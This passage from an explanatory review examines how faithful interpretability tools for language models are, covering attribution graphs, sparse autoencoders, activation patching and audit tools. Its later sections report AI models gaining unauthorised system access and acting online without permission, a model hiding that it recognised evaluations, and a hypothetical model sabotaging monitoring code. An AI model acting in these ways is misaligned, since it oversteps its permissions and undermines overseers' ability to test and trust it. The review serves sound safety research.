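BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but the probe is no evidence that it did. Some findings do pass this control. When the researchers predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of another model, Pythia-160M, its final layers gave clearly better predictions than the random versions.

### Good labels on an untrained model

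Image researchers had met this problem earlier. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. Such a map may trace the outline of a bird because the picture contains a bird, regardless of what the classifier has learned.

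In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, an older method related to the transcoders used to build attribution graphs. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described a sample of the features, based on texts that activated them. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to distinguish tokens that activated the feature from tokens that did not.

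The trained and random models often got similar scores, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it occurred. The labels for the random models were correct, because a feature that responds to "river" can be accurately labeled "river" even if the model has learned nothing about rivers. But most of these features responded to only one word or a few, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, features in later layers depended less on particular words. The standard scores did not reflect this difference.

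Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the directions that features write were random and fixed. In another, the directions that features respond to were. A third let the written directions change, but only within a limited distance of their random starting points. These constrained autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones:

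| Test | Fully trained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to what the model outputs | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for diagrams because editing is an intervention. A researcher can evidently change a model's output precisely using features that are partly random, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the features are the model's own. The third version's features did have some room to learn, though, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. That allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction unrelated to the start.

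Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some of them much more frequent than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

Neither study tested transcoders or built attribution graphs. A graph also explains a particular output, and a random model would not be expected to complete a sentence about Dallas with "Austin". These controls show that interpretable nodes are not evidence for the arrows between them, but not how often a graph of a random model would contain a sensible-looking path. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports more direct evidence on circuits, where exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations even when the weights were random.

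### How a story gets into a diagram

People also add meaning when they label and group the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues mistook their "6 plus 9" lookup feature for a sum feature because of what came next in the texts that activated it. Under the wrong label, a step that combines the inputs looks like the answer, and the diagram no longer shows how the model gets from that step to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also found it hard to tell whether a feature responds only to certain numbers or only seems to because those numbers are common in the sample texts.

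Grouping features into one box can hide their other meanings. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph about Michael Jordan's sport, one box contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They included it deliberately because it plays the same role on this prompt as the other features in the box. That is reasonable for a single prompt, but a reader who sees only the finished diagram can't tell that the feature also responds to "synergy".

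Grouping features can even create a false path. Imagine two features, one that "Dallas" activates but that has no effect on the answer, and one that promotes "Austin" but gets no input from "Dallas". Drawn separately, they don't connect the two cities. Merged into a box labelled "Texas", they appear to form a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the features in a box to promote each other and to have effects in the same direction, which should prevent the worst cases. But they chose groupings partly to illustrate a claim about the mechanism, and they did not measure how coherent the groups are.

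Lindsey and colleagues chose their cases from the minority of prompts whose graphs gave them satisfying insight, which adds to the problem. If a method occasionally produces a neat but false path, searching many prompts for neat paths will find it, just as searching thousands of small brain volumes will find a few that seem to respond to photographs by chance.

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a box to fit its result. They also tried to choose which cases to study before running the interventions, which limits how far they could favour cases whose interventions had worked. These precautions make the interventions more convincing, but they don't correct for the choices made before the interventions.

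An explanation that sounds right to people may not match the model any better than one that doesn't. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, studied a simpler kind of explanation than a diagram, one that highlights the words that led a model to its answer. They kept only the highlighted words and checked whether these preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of words of the same size. For three language models judging whether one sentence follows from another, they also measured how much the highlights overlapped with the words people had marked as reasons. This overlap had almost no correlation with how well the highlights did against the random sets.

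One of their examples is a model that rated "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive. One method highlighted "a" and "movie", which did worse than every random set of words, so the comparison exposed a bad explanation. Another highlighted "gorgeous" and "seductive", as a person might. These words beat 92% of the random sets when the researchers deleted the rest of the sentence, but only 44% when they replaced the rest with words from other reviews. The result of a comparison with random words therefore depends on how researchers remove the other words, and tests of circuits have the same problem. The study did not cover diagrams of a model's internals or test how readers use explanations.

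### A direction that opens a new pathway

Interventions are supposed to catch stories like these, but an intervention can itself create the effect that seems to confirm the story. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a form of activation patching that copies only one direction of a layer's activations from another run. Their simplest example is a network that outputs the number it receives. It has three hidden units:

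- The first copies the input, but the output ignores it.
- The second is always 0, but the output would include twice its value if it changed.
- The third copies the input, and the output includes its value once.

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the number 1 and copies values from a run on 5:

| What the researcher copies | Hidden units | Output |
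|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The first unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The first and second units | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the sum of the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last row shows the illusion. In the run on 5, the first two units add up to 5. Patching along the direction of their sum sets their total to 5 but keeps their difference at 1, as in the original run, so they become 3 and 2. The second unit is now active, which never happens in normal use, and it adds 4 to the output. A diagram with an arrow from this direction to the output would pass the intervention test, although the network normally sends nothing along that route.

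Makelov and colleagues call the second unit's route a dormant pathway. The patch takes information in the first unit that the network doesn't use and sends it through this normally inactive pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about the repeated name's position, and the MLP layer between them makes no significant contribution. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that layer for the position signal using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended.

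They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that the preference disappears:

| What they patched | Reduction in the preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect later layers | 13.5% |
| Only the part that can't | 0% |

Patching one direction within the layer removed almost half of the preference, even though patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. The last two rows come from the researchers' test for the illusion. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its directions have no effect on anything later. If a patched direction carries a real signal, removing the part of it that can't affect later computation should change the result little, but here it removed most of the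 patch's effect.

DAS also found a good direction in the residual stream just after the same layer. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the same kind of removal. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than patching them inside an MLP. They also think the illusion explains why others could edit a fact by changing layers that did not seem to store it.

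### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that such directions are part of how a network represents information, and that a good method should find them. They made two main objections.

First, they argue that the test rejects good directions. They apply it to the toy network's third hidden unit, which everyone agrees carries the number. After they remove the part of that direction that has no effect on the output, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

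This figure comes from patching with the shortened direction that remains after part of the original is removed. Makelov and colleagues instead describe patching along the whole line containing the remaining part, which gives 5, so the third unit passes. But the bad direction also gives 5 under that procedure, because only one line in the toy network can affect the output. The toy network therefore shows how the illusion arises, but not whether the test detects it. The GPT-2 results are better evidence for the test, which clearly separated the two directions there.

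Second, Wu and colleagues think the MLP direction in GPT-2 reveals no relevant structure, because patching it made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Their own work on another model, Alpaca, had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how much patching changes the model's preference for the right name, because several parts of the model contribute to the same signal. A part can matter if patching it removes nearly half of that preference, even if the answer rarely changes.

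Both sides can accept that patching the direction changes the output. They disagree about what that implies for a normal run, and the result for the whole layer matters here. The layer could contain two real signals that cancel, which would explain that result. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would then have to contain such a pair.

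Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally why patching one part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole. They prove that if a researcher splits a state into directions at right angles, the effects of patching the parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. In the toy network, they add up exactly. Patching the sum of the first two units adds 4 to the output and patching their difference subtracts 4, so patching both units has no effect. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back, which can happen even if the part doesn't isolate a concept more cleanly.

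Training can select for such parts. The usual objective for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the resulting directions often had a larger effect than the whole state. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, one direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When they changed only the objective, so that training aimed for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess just before the output disappeared across fourteen models.

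If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it, that alone does not prove the direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues' good direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, while patching the entire residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. Their MLP direction is more suspicious because patching the whole MLP layer did not reduce the preference at all.

The problem applies less directly to attribution graphs, because transcoder features are trained to reproduce a layer's output rather than to change the answer. However, researchers reintroduce some of the same selection when they choose the steering strength or layer with the largest effect.

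### Controls and the errors they catch

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not ask for strict tests in exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. An attribution graph can therefore be useful before anyone has run the controls below. A claim about how the model works needs more:

- A comparison with random networks catches explanations that come from the input, the architecture or the method. Researchers run the whole analysis again on copies of the model with random weights and count how often the result is at least as good. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold. They can also randomise only one layer, or keep the word vectors, to find out where a result comes from. For attribution graphs this control is expensive, because each random copy needs its own transcoders.

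- A comparison with random circuits of equal size catches diagrams that score well only because they include so much of the model. For steering, the random features should come from the same layers, and researchers should change them equally strongly. If they searched for the best setting for the real features, they also have to search for the best setting for the random ones.

- Held-out paraphrases catch diagrams that depend on one wording. Researchers build the diagram on some phrasings of a task and test it on others that they have not looked at. A circuit built from a single sentence template could easily fail, since circuits in GPT-2 small differ so much between templates. Passing is weaker evidence, since Yavuz's neurons for capital cities passed this test but failed the one that used patching.

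- Predictions written down before an intervention catch stories that researchers adjust to fit the result. A useful prediction states which outputs should change, in which direction and roughly by how much. By that standard, the answer of 91 in Ameisen and colleagues' addition experiment, where simple arithmetic predicted 92, would have counted as a miss. Fixing the labels in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues did, goes part of the way. Psychologists adopted a stricter version, the public registration of planned analyses, after many published results failed to replicate.

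- Patching the whole state catches directions whose effect depends on a dormant pathway. It requires no training, so it can't favour larger effects. If one direction changes the answer and the whole layer does not, researchers should look for a pathway that the intervention created, or for real signals that cancel.

- Rival hypotheses catch explanations that fit the evidence no better than an alternative nobody tested. Researchers need an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. The swap of Texas for California was such an experiment, because it tested a two-step route against a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. When no available experiment separates the remaining explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of drawing one.

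## What are these diagrams used for, and how far can users rely on them?

How faithful a causal pathway diagram needs to be depends on what its reader uses it for. A researcher who follows it up with an experiment can find out if it is wrong, but someone who is given a diagram as the reason for a refused loan usually has no way to do so.

| Use | What has to be true | What a false arrow can lead to |
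|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | The diagram leads to good experiments often enough to be worth the time | A wasted experiment |
| Flagging a suspect answer | Some property of the diagram predicts errors on new questions | No harm, as long as the predictions hold |
| Changing a model's behaviour | The change works and does little other damage | A change that fails or works for an unknown reason |
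| Explaining an incident | The arrows match what the model did on that occasion | Developers fix the wrong thing |
| Justifying a decision | The arrows are true, and other analysts would reach the same conclusion | People rely on a reason the model never used |

### Suggesting an experiment

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind worked on for most of 2024, were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. But when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools such as probes and steering did better. Attribution graphs use similar features, so they are probably also most useful for suggesting unexpected explanations.

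A wrong hypothesis mostly wastes time. The estimates given earlier suggest that about a quarter of graphs are useful and that each graph takes two hours to work through. At that rate, finding one useful graph takes about eight hours, though the two estimates come from different settings.

Faithfulness matters a little even here. If a graph leaves out the real cause, researchers will run their experiments on something else, and may stop at the first experiment that works. For example, the best explanation Anthropic found for wrong answers under harm pressure involved which positions attention heads attend to, which an ordinary attribution graph doesn't explain.

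### Flagging a wrong answer

A warning system can work even if nobody understands the diagrams it uses. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions using retrieved documents. These models often give wrong answers even when the documents contain the right one.

The researchers used three sets of questions that require combining several passages. Llama-3 8B Instruct answered them with written reasoning, and another language model judged the answers. For each set, the researchers built attribution graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers, merging the features at each token into one node.

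The graphs for right answers tended to have longer paths and more arrows per node than the graphs for wrong answers, and their influence was less concentrated in a single hub. Suppose a graph has five nodes and four arrows. If the arrows form a chain, the longest path has four steps, and only one of the ten possible groups of three nodes has no arrows within it. If all four arrows point to one hub, which is closer to the shape of the wrong-answer graphs, the longest path has one step, and four of the ten groups have no arrows within them.

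Guo and colleagues then trained a small neural network to tell the graphs apart. For each set of questions, they used half the graphs for training and validation and the other half for testing. Half the test answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. Their only baseline was to ask Llama whether its own answer was correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The classifier's accuracy was on average 11.53% higher than this baseline's. This may be a relative gain, because the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement.

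The result shows that the graphs contain information missing from the model's own verdict. A probe on the model's activations would take much less computation and might work as well, so the result doesn't show that anyone needs a graph to get that information. A classifier given only the answer's length would be a useful control, because longer answers produce graphs with more nodes, which can lengthen their paths. The researchers trained and tested on the same kinds of questions, so the warning might not work on others.

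The paper calls wrong answers "unfaithful", but its labels record only whether an answer was correct, not whether the graph matches the model's computation. It also defines a "branch" as two nodes pointing to a third and describes this as information merging, but later treats branches as a sign of information spreading out. The classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on which interpretation is right.

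### Changing the answer

Guo and colleagues also used the graphs to choose an intervention. They gave Llama 667 questions, each with both relevant and distracting passages. When the model answered correctly, more influence passed between the words of the question, especially in the early layers. When it answered wrongly, more influence passed between the question and parts of the answer taken from the passages. The researchers concluded that the model was matching the passages to the question superficially, before it had worked out what the question meant.

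In the early layers, they therefore multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened attention between the question and the words the model had generated. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 right answers. For example, when asked which character a certain singer plays in the film *Country Strong*, the model originally gave the singer's name, Tim McGraw. After the change, it gave the character's name, James Canter.

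This is a practical gain, but only weak evidence that the graphs showed the true cause. The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they can't explain the attention weights that the researchers changed. Guo and colleagues also compared the result only with the unmodified model. Applying the same multipliers to other layers or other groups of words would show whether the graphs had identified the right place to intervene.

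### Explaining an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards and got onto the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

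These causes call for different remedies. Engineers can fix a misconfiguration without understanding the model, but attributing an action to motivated reasoning is a claim about how the model decided. If a diagram wrongly supports that claim, developers may train the model against something that wasn't the cause, and the behaviour may return.

Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be sabotaging the monitoring, or it might be confused. He expects people won't respond properly unless investigators can make a rigorous case for what happened and why.

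An attribution graph can support only part of that case. It explains one token, while an agent may write many thousands during an incident. Investigators have to decide which token mattered before they build the graph, and they can't use even a perfectly faithful graph to check whether they chose the right one.

Other tools can help users decide where to look. Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA as a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that carry information about the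 activation.

In the audit, NLAs revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. In a separate test, automated auditors with NLAs did better than the baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

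An NLA outputs text about a single activation, with no causal arrows. The text can indicate that the model represented the situation as a test, but researchers need an intervention to show that this representation changed what the model did.

### Justifying a decision

Mahale designed his study of conflicting circuits around a legal filing. In his scenario, a company must document how a high-risk AI system reaches its decisions, and an analyst provides a circuit as evidence. A second competent analyst then examines the same system with the same tool but with different, equally defensible settings. Mahale argues that the filing is worth something only if the second analyst would file a compatible account.

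The scenario is based on the European Union's AI Act, which Mahale quotes from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. According to his paper, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the systems' general logic in technical documentation. He also quotes Article 86(1), which gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system". None of the passages he quotes mentions circuits, so a company might meet these requirements with other evidence. His study tests whether a circuit would be good enough if a company chose to file one.

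Mahale proposes a simple criterion. Evidence is fit to file if

share of analyses that give the most common claim ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of dissenting analyses that a regulator will tolerate. The loosest tolerance he considers is 0.2, which requires 80% of analyses to give the same claim. In his main test, only 41% did.

He also wrote a version of the claim for the person affected by a decision. It begins with the part of the input that mattered most, which is more useful to someone who wants to challenge the decision than a statement about layers. Even the simplest version, which allowed only two claims, reached just 73%.

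Passing at 80% would still be a modest achievement, because two randomly chosen analyses would disagree about a third of the time. Both would give the most common claim in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and they could agree on a different claim in at most another 4%.

A regulator could reduce the disagreement by prescribing the settings, but could easily prescribe the wrong ones. The combination of ablation type and replacement values accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the choice of metric accounted for less than 1%. Yet the metric influenced the claims most, and fixing the ablation type only lowered the disagreement rate from 73% to 70%.

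Agreement would not make a claim true either, so the evidence has to pass tests of faithfulness as well as meet Mahale's criterion. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and an official filing could make that confidence harder to correct.

### What the laboratories now do

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to understand models completely. DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on tasks researchers can test today. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing more complex ones only when those fail.

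In his talk, Nanda explains the change partly with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in a set of tests, but only because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference as the model ran, it seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests. Nanda points out that attempts at near-complete reverse engineering contributed almost nothing to this result.

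His team's experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason. In the first half of 2024, the team tried to improve scores for how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations in an interpretable way, but Nanda doesn't think he learned much from this work. The team made more progress once it tested what the autoencoders were useful for. He also notes that models have become capable enough for researchers to directly study behaviour such as recognising when they are being tested.

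Nanda does not name unfaithful diagrams as a reason. His closest remark is that researchers can easily fool themselves without an objective task to check their results, which applies to every method, not only attribution graphs.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to the change, arguing that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so before they had invented their theories. Nanda's approach leaves some room for curiosity, because his team explores freely for about two weeks before looking for a task that can show whether it has found something true and useful.

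A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. According to the update, the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In the year before the update, it put more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also began to study how models think at other levels of abstraction.

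Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work requires, rather than errors in attribution graphs. He says researchers need interpretability now to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use. Models are also doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Recent incidents have also increased the need to investigate what a model was thinking when it acted.

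Some researchers outside these laboratories remain more ambitious. Cammarata, for instance, thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

Monitoring depends less on a diagram's arrows than investigation does, because a monitor can be useful if it shows what a model is representing, even if it doesn't show how that leads to the output. One of Anthropic's recent tools, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It estimates how activations at each layer tend to affect what the model goes on to write, by averaging slopes over many token positions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a version that was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate average for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results.

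On the Dallas question, such a tool might list "Texas", but the list alone wouldn't show whether the model used Texas to reach "Austin". Nor would a list show an investigator which part of a prompt led a model to break a rule. To find out, the investigator has to change the suspected part, or the model's representation of it, and see whether the action changes.
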